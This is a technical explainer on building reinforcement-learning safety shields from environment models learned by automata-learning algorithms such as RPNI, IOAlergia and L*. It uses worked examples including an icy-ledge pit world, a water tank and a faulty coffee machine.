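# Building safety shields from environment models learned by automata learning

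## What is a safety shield, and why learn the model behind it?

A safety shield is a component between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment. At each step, it allows only the actions that a model of the environment shows to be safe enough. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines. The people who built the first shields assumed that an engineer would supply the model, but often nobody can. Automata learning algorithms, which infer a finite-state machine from a system's behaviour, can build the model from data instead.

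Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make decisions by trial and error. The agent picks an action, and the environment changes and returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many runs, called episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as it can get. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions cause damage. A designer can put a large penalty on crashing, but the agent learns about the penalty only by crashing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), lists two families of remedy besides shielding: reshaping the reward so that safe actions earn more, and adding a second cost function that constrains the training. A shield stops dangerous actions from reaching the environment, both during training and afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues stress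 that this guarantee is always relative to the model of the environment, so the shield will not protect against a danger the model leaves out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning by adapting an earlier technique for enforcing rules on a running system. It describes two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield (called a pre-shield in later papers) gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which works even if the agent has finished learning and has no information about the shield. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), one of the first attempts to shield with a learned model, uses the preemptive kind because it leaves the agent the most freedom to explore.

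### Traces, states and observations

Suppose an agent starts on solid ground and has to cross a pit. It can go left to tile A or right to tile B. Both tiles are narrow ledges, and the agent's sensors return the observation "ledge" on both. From either tile, it can cross "fast" or "slow". If it crosses fast, it falls into the pit with probability 0.05 from A and 0.25 from B, perhaps because B is icy and the sensors don't detect ice. If it crosses slowly, it falls with probability 0.02 from either tile.

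A trace records one episode as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. Two traces from this world are "start, left, ledge, fast, far side" and "start, right, ledge, fast, pit". The letters A and B appear in neither trace because they name a difference the sensors don't detect.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a world. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The pit world has five states: start, A, B, far side and pit. In state B, "fast" leads to the pit with probability 0.25 and to the far side with probability 0.75.

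The states of an MDP need not be observable. A deterministic labelled MDP gives each state a label, which is what the agent observes there, and requires that the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. In Tappler and colleagues' formulation, if one action in one state can lead to two different states, those two must have different labels. The pit world meets this condition because no single action leads from the start to both A and B, which share a label, and the two outcomes of "fast" have different labels, "pit" and "far side". It would fail if "left" led to A half the time and to B the other half, because the observation "ledge" would not be enough to tell which state the agent had reached. The condition lets anyone who has the model track the agent's state at run time from observations and actions alone. For example, if the agent takes "left"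 from the start and observes "ledge", it must be in A.

A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine that answers each input with one fixed output and one fixed next state, so it contains no probabilities. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) uses one to describe a 100-litre water tank with a valve. The states are the water levels from 0 to 100, and the outputs are "low", "safe" and "high". Inflow and outflow vary at random, so the machine takes them as part of its input. Each input pairs the controller's action (open or close the valve) with the amounts of water flowing in and out, which are treated as a second player's move. At level 40, for example, "open" with 2 litres in and 1 litre out always leads to level 41 and the output "safe".

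### Shields that tolerate no risk

Besides a model, a shield needs a safety specification, which states what must never happen. Engineers usually write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, "never enter a pit" becomes G(¬pit), where G stands for "globally" and means "at every step", and ¬ means "not". A specification is a safety specification if every violation shows up after finitely many steps, so it can restrict timing as well as location. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the water tank, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to reduce wear on the hardware.

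Their shield is computed by solving a two-player safety game. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome the model permits, however unlikely. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set whatever the agent does, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever outcome the environment picks, and the shield allows exactly those actions.

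The game for the tank has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second and there may be no outflow, so a tank at 94 litres can reach 100 before the valve can be closed. An agent without a shield would learn this by letting the tank overflow.

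Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never violates the specification as long as the real environment does only what the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow regardless of what the agent did next. For both results, the model can be coarse, with far fewer states than the real environment, provided it permits everything the real environment can do, even if it also permits more.

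This kind of shield fails in the pit world. Even a slow crossing can end in the pit, and the game treats a 2% outcome the same as a certain one, so A and B both lie outside the winning region. Every first action leads to one of them, so the start lies outside too, and the shield has no action to allow there.

### Shields that tolerate a little

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) modeled the environment with probabilities instead of treating it as an adversary. Their shield blocks an action when it is too much riskier than the safest available one. They tested it on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots in a warehouse. In both, the shielded agents learned better policies with fewer safety violations.

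The version that the work on learned shields uses rests on the safety value. Write val(s, a, h) for the highest probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s. The number h is the horizon. "Highest" means that the agent acts as safely as possible after that one action. The calculation runs backwards from the horizon:

$$val(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s',h-1)$$

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a. V(s, h) is 0 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, V(s, 0) is 1, and for longer horizons V(s, h) is the largest val(s, b, h) over all actions b. The shield then blocks action a in state s when

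$$val(s,a,h)<\lambda\cdot\max_{b}\,val(s,b,h)$$

The threshold λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows every action. Tappler and colleagues set λ = 0.95 and h = 2 in their experiments, which use grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits.

A horizon of one step is enough on the two ledges. Crossing slowly has the best value on both tiles, 0.98, so with λ = 0.95 the threshold is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

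| Tile | Action | Safety value | Bar | Correct shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast | 0.95 | 0.931 | allows |
| A | slow | 0.98 | 0.931 | allows |
| B | fast | 0.75 | 0.931 | blocks |
| B | slow | 0.98 | 0.931 | allows |

A shield built from a learned model of this world should reproduce the last column of the table. This is hard because "fast" gets a different verdict on two tiles that look the same.

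One step earlier, at the start, h = 2. "Left" and "right" both have the value 0.98, although B is the worse place to be, because the calculation assumes that the agent will then cross slowly. Step-by-step shields like this one evaluate each decision separately and assume good behaviour afterwards, so they do not cap the risk of a whole episode, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

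A threshold of 0.95 can be much stricter in one paper than in another, because the rules differ. Jansen and colleagues compare chances of falling, whereas the formula above compares chances of staying up. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the smallest risk available, where δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, it would block "fast" even on A, since 0.95 × 0.05 is 0.0475 and the smallest risk is 0.02. It would give the verdicts in the table only if δ were above 0.08 and no higher than 0.4. Wherever some action carries no risk, their rule blocks every action that carries any, for every δ above zero.

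A shield can instead use a fixed limit on risk. The 2025 survey by Könighofer and colleagues defines an action as safe if the risk that remains after it, under the safest continuation, is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, this agrees with the table. With ε = 0.01, it blocks all four entries and leaves the agent with no allowed action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) handles that case by falling back on the safest available action. A relative threshold avoids the problem because it is a fraction of the safest action's value, so that action is always allowed.

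The shield looks only h steps ahead because small risks add up. An agent that had to make a hundred slow crossings in a row would have about a 13% chance of surviving them all. Over an unlimited future of such crossings, every action has the value 0, so the relative rule can no longer distinguish between them. Errors in the model also accumulate over a long horizon. With a short horizon, however, the shield can allow the agent to reach a state where all the remaining options are bad. The survey suggests basing the horizon on a practical limit, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

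These shields work when the model is correct. The survey demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid buildings while wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05. The horizon was 20 steps and ε was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route but collided often while learning it. With ε = 0, it flew the long way around the building. The other two shields allowed a little risk, so the drone could pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance. It learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with no shield or with ε = 0.

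Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most of the experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. An agent that never meets a danger can't learn about it. So the shield and the model behind it have to stay in use after training.

### When nobody supplies the model

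The discussion above took the probabilities as given, and the pit world's table is correct only because its author invented the world. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the knowledge a shield requires is seldom available in practice. Waga and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is particularly useful where no model of the system exists or where the model is too large to search. A safety method that requires a model therefore excludes many of the cases where reinforcement learning is most useful.

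The missing model is often small, though, because it only has to cover what affects safety. In the PAC-MAN and warehouse studies, Jansen and colleagues could ignore which rewards the agent had already collected, so their models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full ones.

How much of the model is missing varies. In much of the literature, the states and the connections between them are known, and only the transition probabilities are missing. Jansen and colleagues were partly in this position. They had the map and estimated how the other characters move on it by counting how often each took each turn. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) did something similar for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, where a state is the number of cars waiting on each road plus the controller's current command. They state that since the structure is known, learning about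 the environment amounts to estimating its transition probabilities.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) work this case out in detail in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. If 200 fast crossings from B end in 50 falls, the estimated probability of falling is about 0.25. Some of their estimators return an interval instead of a single number, so that the shield can account for limited data. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the application tolerates 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action because the upper bound is above 20%, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and lets the agent try it, which also brings in more data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise learn a set of possible probabilities for each state and action,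 and design the shield for the worst case in that set.

Keeping this tally requires knowing that A and B are different places and which of them the agent is standing on. If only the traces are available, the simplest approach is to treat every observation as a state, which is what an earlier method called cautious reinforcement learning does, according to Waga and colleagues. The tally then has one row for "ledge", which combines the falls from A and B. The estimated risk of "fast" is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, depending on how often the agent went left. The shield has to give the same verdict for both tiles, and that verdict is wrong on one of them. As long as the tiles share a row, more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

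The traces still contain the information needed to separate the tiles. Histories that begin with "left" or "right" lead to the same observation, but a fast crossing fails about one time in twenty after "left" and one in four after "right". By comparing what follows different histories, an algorithm can detect this difference and create two states for the one observation. It can also merge histories that lead to the same kind of future into one state, so that data from one path improves the estimates for the other. Learning the states means deciding which histories to keep separate. The algorithm then estimates the probabilities from counts within each state. Passive algorithms such as RPNI and IOAlergia learn from previously recorded traces, while active algorithms descended from L* choose which action sequences to try.

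Either way, learning the model takes data, and in a world with pits the agent gets some of that data by falling in. Brorholt and colleagues consider it hardly applicable in the real world to collect data first, learn a full model from it and only then compute a shield, because nothing protects the agent while it collects. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead start from existing data, taken from earlier runs or a simulator. Tappler and colleagues accept the early accidents. Their first shield allows every action, and the agent replaces it with a better one as it collects more traces.

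## How do passive learners build a model from recorded traces?

A passive learner has to work out the states from a fixed collection of traces. Waga and colleagues build their shields with RPNI, and Tappler and colleagues build theirs with IOAlergia. Both algorithms first arrange the traces in a tree and then merge the parts that look like the same state. RPNI merges two parts unless the result would contradict a recorded trace, while IOAlergia, which is meant for environments where chance plays a part, merges them unless a statistical test detects a difference.

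### The tree of histories

Suppose the agent in the pit world has recorded 2,000 episodes. It went left in 1,900 of them and right in 100, and it crossed each ledge fast half the time.

| History | Fast crossings | Falls | Slow crossings | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, left, ledge (tile A) | 950 | 48 | 950 | 19 |
| start, right, ledge (tile B) | 50 | 12 | 50 | 1 |

The algorithm arranges these traces in a prefix tree. The root stands for the start of every episode, and each branch adds an action and the observation that followed it. Two traces share a path until they first differ, so each node stands for one history. The pit world's tree has 11 nodes: the root, a "ledge" node after "left", another after "right", and four endings below each ledge node (far side or pit, after a fast or a slow crossing).

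Traces can share a path because, in a deterministic labelled MDP, two episodes with the same history must have reached the same state.

The tree is already a model of sorts, but it only reproduces the recorded episodes. It has four separate "far side" nodes, although there is only one far side. It also has no loops, so it could not describe an episode longer than the longest recorded one, even in a world where an agent can wander indefinitely. Merging nodes removes the duplicates, creates loops and pools the data from different histories.

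*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the red-blue framework, the merging procedure that RPNI and IOAlergia share. Each red node is a distinct state of the final model, and blue nodes are the non-red children of red nodes. At first, only the root is red. The algorithm compares a blue node with the red nodes and merges it with a compatible one. If there is none, the blue node becomes red and its children become blue. The algorithm stops when no blue nodes remain.

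A tree with a million nodes has about half a trillion pairs, but the colours save a great deal of work because the algorithm only has to compare red nodes with blue ones. The order of the comparisons also matters, because an algorithm that accepts the first possible merge may get a different model if it starts with a different pair. RPNI works from the root towards the leaves, taking the blue node with the shortest history first and breaking ties alphabetically.

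Merging two nodes usually forces other merges, because the resulting state can have only one successor for each combination of action and observation. The algorithm therefore has to merge the two nodes' matching children, then the children of those children, and so on down the tree.

### RPNI merges unless the data contradict it

RPNI stands for "regular positive and negative inference". Oncina and García introduced it in 1993 for automata that accept or reject strings, and later software extended it to Mealy machines. Two nodes of a Mealy machine contradict each other if the same action got different outputs. The contradiction may lie several steps down. In an example from von Berg and Aichernig, there are two actions, x and y, two outputs, a and b, and three traces:

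- x gets a, x gets a, x gets a
- x gets a, x gets a, y gets a
- y gets b

RPNI rejects a merge of the root with the node after one x, even though x produces a at both. If they were the same state, x would lead from the root back to the root, and so would two x's. But y produced b at the root and a after two x's. Because the merge fails, the node after one x becomes red.

The remaining nodes merge without contradiction, leaving a machine with two states. From either state, x leads to the second state and y leads to the first. The output for y is b in the first state and a in the second. No trace continues after a y, so the data don't determine where y leads. RPNI sends it back to the first state because no trace contradicts that choice.

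Such guesses can protect an agent. If RPNI merges a new place with one where the agent once crashed, the shield blocks the action that caused the crash before the agent tries it in the new place. Waga and colleagues rely on this effect to prevent accidents.

The guesses can also be wrong, and often are early in training. For example, in a simplified version of CliffWalk, one of Waga and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to walk around a cliff to reach a goal. It observes only whether a move was safe, ended in a fall or reached the goal. Suppose the cliff is immediately to the right of the starting tile. In its first episode, the agent moves right and falls. In its second, it moves up safely, and the episode ends there.

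The node after "up" has no recorded future, so nothing distinguishes it from the start, and RPNI merges them. In the resulting model, "up" leads back to the start, where "right" causes a fall. The shield therefore also blocks "right" in the upper row, where it is safe. Only traces that contain a move right from the upper row could refute the merge, and the shield prevents that move, so collecting more traces under this shield cannot correct the model.

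Waga and colleagues therefore require positive evidence before merging nodes. Their variant of RPNI merges two nodes only if they share a recorded continuation, with the same actions and outputs, that is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. In the example, the node after "up" has no continuation, so it is not merged with the start node. "Right" then has no recorded outcome in the upper row. Their shield allows actions with unknown outcomes, so the agent can try it. The agent moves right, nothing happens to it, and from then on the data contradict the merge.

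They set the threshold from the length of the episodes so far. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{MinDepth}=\min\left(\frac{\lceil L_{\max}-\bar L\,\rceil}{\bar L},\;5\right)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode, $\bar L$ is the average length so far, and the brackets round up to a whole number. If episodes can last 100 steps and the average is 10, the fraction is 9 and the cap reduces it to 5. At an average of 25 the threshold is 3, and at 50 it is 1. The idea is that episodes are short while the agent keeps failing, so the algorithm merges cautiously at first and more freely later.

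That reasoning fits tasks in which failure ends an episode and success prolongs it. In tasks with a goal to reach, a skilled agent also finishes quickly, so the threshold could stay high even when data are plentiful. A higher threshold makes the algorithm merge less, so the learned model predicts fewer dangers. Waga and colleagues leave the best choice of threshold to future work.

The idea of counting evidence for a merge comes from evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), an algorithm that Lang, Pearlmutter and Price published in 1998. EDSM scores each possible merge by how many comparisons between nodes it passes, and carries out the highest-scoring merge first. Waga and colleagues instead require a minimum amount of evidence for each merge.

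Neither version of RPNI can learn the pit world. After "left" and "fast", the agent reached the far side 902 times and fell 48 times. The same actions produced two different outputs, so the traces contradict each other before any merging begins. Waga and colleagues avoid this by recording chance events as moves of the environment, as with the water flows in the tank. This works only if sensors can detect those events. For their experiments, they removed all other randomness from the environments.

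### IOAlergia tests for a difference

The statistical approach goes back to ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. ALERGIA learns automata that generate strings at random, without anyone choosing actions. It also merges nodes of a prefix tree, but decides which to merge by comparing how often each symbol comes next. In *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, Carrasco and Oncina (1999) showed that the running time of such algorithms grows linearly with sample size.

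In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), Mao, Chen and colleagues added actions and named the result IOAlergia, with "IO" standing for input and output. IOAlergia is used in shielding, and *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) also applies it to a world where the agent may see only the number of the room it is in.

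IOAlergia stores a count on every branch of the tree: how many traces took this action at this node and then got this observation. Two nodes are compatible if they meet three conditions:

1. They carry the same observation.
2. For every action, each possible next observation followed about equally often at both nodes.
3. Every pair of children that follows the same action and the same observation is compatible as well.

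The test in the second condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose the agent took an action $n_1$ times at one node and $n_2$ times at the other, and a certain observation followed $f_1$ and $f_2$ times. The two frequencies count as different if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right|\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}$$

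The setting α (written ε in the papers) controls how readily the algorithm separates nodes. If the agent never took the action at one of the nodes, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the pair passes.

The third condition repeats the first two at every level of both subtrees. The ledges can be told apart without it because their next observations differ. If each ledge were two tiles long, the agent would see "ledge" again after one step on either of them, and only comparing the children could separate them. Traces spread out over more branches deeper in the tree, so the counts there are smaller and detecting a difference takes more data.

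With α = 0.05, the pit world goes as follows. The root is red and the two ledge nodes are blue. The node after "left" carries a different observation from the root, so it becomes red. The algorithm then compares the node after "right" with it. Both carry "ledge". Fast crossings ended in a fall 48 times in 950 at one node and 12 times in 50 at the other, which is 0.051 against 0.24. The difference is 0.189. The bound is

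$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{950}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{50}}\right)\sqrt{\frac12\ln 40}\approx 0.174\times 1.358\approx 0.236$$

So the difference is too small to count. Slow crossings ended in a fall 2% of the time at both nodes, and nothing follows the endings that could be compared, so the nodes are compatible.

The algorithm merges them in two steps. First it redirects the branch for "right" to the node after "left". Then it folds the second subtree into the first, adding up the counts on matching branches. The merged ledge has 60 falls in 1,000 fast crossings and 20 in 1,000 slow ones. After that, the endings below it become blue. The first "far side" node and the first "pit" node become red, and the duplicates merge into them.

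Finally, the algorithm divides each count by the total for its node and action to get probabilities. The learned model has four states instead of five, and "fast" leads from the ledge to the pit with probability 0.06.

A shield built from this model gives "fast" a safety value of 0.94 and "slow" a value of 0.98. With λ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the shield allows "fast" on both tiles, although it should block it on B.

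Twice as many episodes with the same proportions of falls would have prevented the mistake:

| | 2,000 episodes | 4,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in fast crossings from A | 48 of 950 | 96 of 1,900 |
| Falls in fast crossings from B | 12 of 50 | 24 of 100 |
| Difference in frequency | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Bound at α = 0.05 | 0.236 | 0.167 |
| States in the learned model | 4 | 5 |
| Safety value of "fast" at B | 0.94 | 0.76 |
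| Shield's verdict on "fast" at B | allows | blocks |

IOAlergia never undoes a merge within a run. Tappler and colleagues work around this by rerunning it on all the traces collected so far, so a wrong merge in one round can disappear in the next. This would probably work for the icy ledge, but only after more accidents. The shield allows "fast" at B, so the agent keeps falling, and eventually the traces contain enough falls for IOAlergia to separate the tiles. The mistake in the cliff example is harder to correct because the shield blocks the action that would expose it.

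The learner also has to find out which actions are possible in each state. Mao and colleagues let the agent try any action in any state. An impossible action leaves the state unchanged and returns an error message, which counts as an ordinary observation in the test. With enough attempts, two nodes that allow different actions will fail the test.

### Why the test misses the icy ledge

Twelve falls in 50 crossings is strong evidence that B is more dangerous than the merged model implies. If the true risk were 6%, the chance of 12 or more falls would be about 3 in 100,000. The test still treats the difference as possible noise because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold for every probability, including those near one half, where observed frequencies vary most. The bound is just as wide for rare events, even though their frequencies vary much less. This is a drawback for a shield,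 because the accidents it should prevent are usually rare.

More data from A would not help either. With 12 falls in 50 crossings from B, the bound can't drop below 0.192, however often the agent crosses from A. Another 50 fast crossings from B, with the same share of falls, would lower it to 0.180 and separate the tiles. The bound depends mostly on the smaller sample, so the learner tends to merge a place the agent seldom visits with one it visits often.

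The other way to separate the tiles is to change α. With α = 0.2, the bound on the original data is 0.187, just under the observed difference. Mao and colleagues (2012) describe α as a limit on the chance of wrongly separating two nodes that represent the same state. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) corrects this limit to 2α, so α = 0.05 allows up to a 10% chance of such an error in a single comparison.

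A small α widens the bound and makes the algorithm merge more states, so it is not necessarily the careful choice for a shield. The worse error for a shield is merging a dangerous state with a safe one, and α does not limit the chance of that. A large α makes the algorithm split states that belong together, which leaves less data for estimating each state's probabilities.

Mao and colleagues choose α automatically. They run IOAlergia with many values and keep the model with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises size:

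$$\text{BIC}=\log P(\text{data}\mid\text{model})-\tfrac12\,|Q|\,|A|\,|O|\,\log N$$

Here |Q|, |A| and |O| are the numbers of states, actions and possible observations, and N is the number of symbols in the traces. In the pit world, the wrong model, with four states, would score better. Splitting the ledge into two states improves the first term by only about 9, because the score measures how well the model predicts all the traces together and only one fast crossing in twenty started from B. With four actions, four observations and 10,000 symbols, the extra state increases the penalty by about 74. The four-state model would still score better with 4,000 episodes, and the five-state model would need roughly ten times the original data to score better.

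Mao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with three reels, where the player chooses which reel to spin next. With four spins, the true model has 437 states. IOAlergia learned a model with 436 states from 5,832 traces and one with 437 from 23,246. Values of α from 0.002 to about 0.155 gave the best score. For a machine with ten spins and about 180,000 traces, the best range was 0.00006 to 0.004, so 0.05 would have been too high. These results are less encouraging for shields than they look, because each observation contains the symbols on all the reels and the number of spins so far, which leaves few states that look alike for the test to separate.

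The tree also splits the data for a single state across several nodes. IOAlergia runs every test on an untouched copy of the original tree, even after it has merged nodes in the working copy. If the agent could reach A by five routes, the untouched tree would hold five nodes for A, with about 190 fast crossings each. A comparison between any one of them and B would have a bound of 0.291, although the agent had made 950 fast crossings from A in all.

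Some versions of ALERGIA pool the counts after each merge and run later tests on the pooled data. Mao and colleagues (2016) do not, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes an independent random sample, and two samples combined after passing a similarity test no longer form one. Their tests therefore use less data, but their proofs remain valid. When they tried both methods in a few experiments, the learned models differed only slightly.

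### One history, two places

With more data, the learner would eventually separate the ledges, because "left" always leads to A and "right" always leads to B. If "left" could lead to either tile, the pit world would no longer be a deterministic labelled MDP, and the tree would have a single node for both tiles, which state merging can't split.

Mao and colleagues tried this case with a second slot machine. Its middle reel has two kinds of "bar" that look identical but change the odds on the other reels. The true model of the four-spin game has 510 states. IOAlergia learned a model with 437 states, the same number as for the ordinary machine, and missed the states that the second bar adds. The learned model still gave good estimates of the player's best overall chance of each prize.

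The learned models were far off in some situations. On the true slot machine, the player has at best a 30% chance of a third bar when the first two reels show bars and the third has not yet been spun. The learned models' estimates were between 3% and 8%, depending on the number of spins in the game. Good overall averages are therefore little reassurance for shielding, because a shield relies on estimates of the risk of one action in one situation.

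A learned model can also have too many states. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) points out that IOAlergia can only approximate an environment that is not a deterministic labelled MDP, and that the approximation often has more states than the original. This can happen because later observations are evidence about which hidden state the system was in, so different histories require different predictions.

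### AALpy and LearnLib

Researchers rarely have to program these algorithms from scratch. Waga and colleagues use the version of RPNI in LearnLib, a Java library. AALpy, a Python library, offers both RPNI and IOAlergia. Von Berg and Aichernig rebuilt AALpy's passive learning around one general merging procedure. The user specifies what kind of automaton to learn, when two nodes are compatible and, optionally, how to rank the possible merges. RPNI then takes only a few lines of code. IOAlergia also needs the statistical test, where α is 0.05 by default.

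The generality reduces speed somewhat. On data from Abbadingo, a competition for learning automata, AALpy's RPNI took about seven times as long as LearnLib's. It still learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. IOAlergia also handled large inputs in the slot machine experiments, where it reduced a tree of more than 1.1 million nodes to a model with 1,727 states in under eight minutes, not counting repeated runs to find the best α.

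Von Berg and Aichernig also tested IOAlergia on a small amount of data. They simulated a faulty car alarm that, when the car is locked but a door is open, fails to register the closing of the door 10% of the time. They recorded 200 traces of 10 to 20 random actions each. With α = 0.05, IOAlergia merged states too aggressively and got the number of states wrong by one, which they describe as a known problem when data are scarce.

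They then tried several changes. One version ranked the merges by evidence, as EDSM does, and ran the tests on the merged model instead of the original tree. Its only mistake was merging the state in which the fault has occurred with the matching state of a working alarm. Another version used knowledge about cars to forbid merging any two nodes that differ in whether the car is locked or the door is open. It made the same mistake, because the lock and the door are in the same position in both states. The pit world example had the same kind of error, with the icy tile in place of the faulty state.

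Another algorithm treated rare outcomes as recording errors and removed them. It recovered the model of a working alarm perfectly. This is useful for learning how the alarm is supposed to behave, but a shield's model must include the rare outcomes. In the pit world, the same clean-up would delete every fall, because most fast crossings succeed even on the icy tile.

More traces correct such mistakes only if they cover the relevant states and actions. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) note in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* that the quality of a passively learned model depends largely on the sample. Fifty more fast crossings from B would have let the learner tell the ledges apart, but a passive learner cannot send the agent back to make them.

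## How does active learning choose its own tests?

An active learner can send the agent back for more data. It chooses a sequence of actions, runs it on the system, and uses the result to decide what to run next. Most active algorithms are based on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata that accept or reject strings. Tappler and colleagues extended it to MDPs in 2019. Their algorithm gathers data where the model has too little, which is what the pit world needed. The drawback is that it measures how dangerous an action is by performing it many times.

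### L* and the observation table

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) illustrates L* with strings that contain an even number of a's and an even number of b's. A box with two buttons and a lamp behaves the same way. Each button flips a hidden switch, and the lamp is lit only when both switches are in their original positions. The box has four states, but an observer sees only whether the lamp is lit.

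L* uses two kinds of query, and Angluin calls whatever answers them the teacher. In a membership query, L* checks whether the automaton accepts a given string, here whether the lamp is lit after a given sequence of presses. In an equivalence query, L* submits a finished model, called the hypothesis. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the hypothesis and the box differ.

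The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses, and each column for further presses that follow it. Each cell records the lamp after both. Two sequences that lead to the same state must have identical rows, so L* treats sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state until it finds evidence that they don't. The upper part holds the sequences that represent states. The lower part extends each of them by one press, which shows where the transitions lead.

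At first, the upper part contains only the empty sequence, after which the lamp is lit, and the only column is "press nothing more". In the lower part, the lamp is dark after a and after b, but no row in the upper part is dark. The table is therefore not closed, meaning that a transition leads to a state the upper part lacks. L* moves a to the upper part and queries its extensions, finding that the lamp is lit after aa and dark after ab. Every lower row now matches an upper one, so the learner can build a hypothesis with two states. In this hypothesis, either button turns the lamp off when it is lit. When the lamp is dark, a turns it on and b does nothing.

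Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample aba. The hypothesis predicts that the lamp is lit, but it is dark because the second switch has flipped only once. L* adds every prefix of the counterexample to the upper part, which now contains the empty sequence, a, ab and aba. The rows for a and ab are both dark, but pressing a again lights the lamp after a and not after ab. The table is therefore not consistent, meaning that two rows counted as one state have different successors. L* adds the column "then a" to separate them. The rows for ab and aba still agree, but pressing b lights the lamp only after aba, so L* adds the column "then b".

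| Presses so far | Then nothing | Then a | Then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | lit | dark | dark |
| a | dark | lit | dark |
| ab | dark | dark | dark |
| aba | dark | dark | lit |

The four rows all differ, every one-press extension matches one of them, and the teacher confirms the model. L* must eventually stop, because each hypothesis is the smallest model that fits the table and each counterexample requires at least one more state.

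Later versions of L* learn Mealy machines by recording outputs in the cells. Like RPNI, they assume that the same sequence always gets the same answer, so they can't learn the pit world.

### Cells that hold probabilities

Tappler and colleagues first describe an ideal version in which the teacher knows all the probabilities. An output distribution query replaces the membership query. It consists of a trace followed by an action, and the teacher returns the probability of each next observation. A column can contain a single action or several actions with observations between them. Two rows match if their traces end in the same observation and all their cells agree.

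Their example is a faulty coffee machine. It beeps when someone inserts a coin. After that, pressing the button produces coffee with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the machine resets itself and shows "init" again. This is part of its table:

| Part | Trace | Then button | Then coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | init | init 1 | beep 1 |
| upper | init, coin, beep | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 |
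| upper | init, coin, beep, button, coffee | init 1 | beep 1 |
| lower | init, button, init | init 1 | beep 1 |
| lower | init, coin, beep, button, init | init 1 | beep 1 |
| lower | init, coin, beep, coin, beep | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 |

The learner starts with the "init" row alone. Traces that end in "beep" and "coffee" match no row in the upper part of the table, so they move up and become states. The "coffee" and "init" rows have the same cells, but their last observations differ, so they remain separate states. The fifth row records a failed purchase and matches the first row exactly, so the failure leads back to the initial state. The last row shows that a second coin changes nothing. The learner copies the transition probabilities from the cells.

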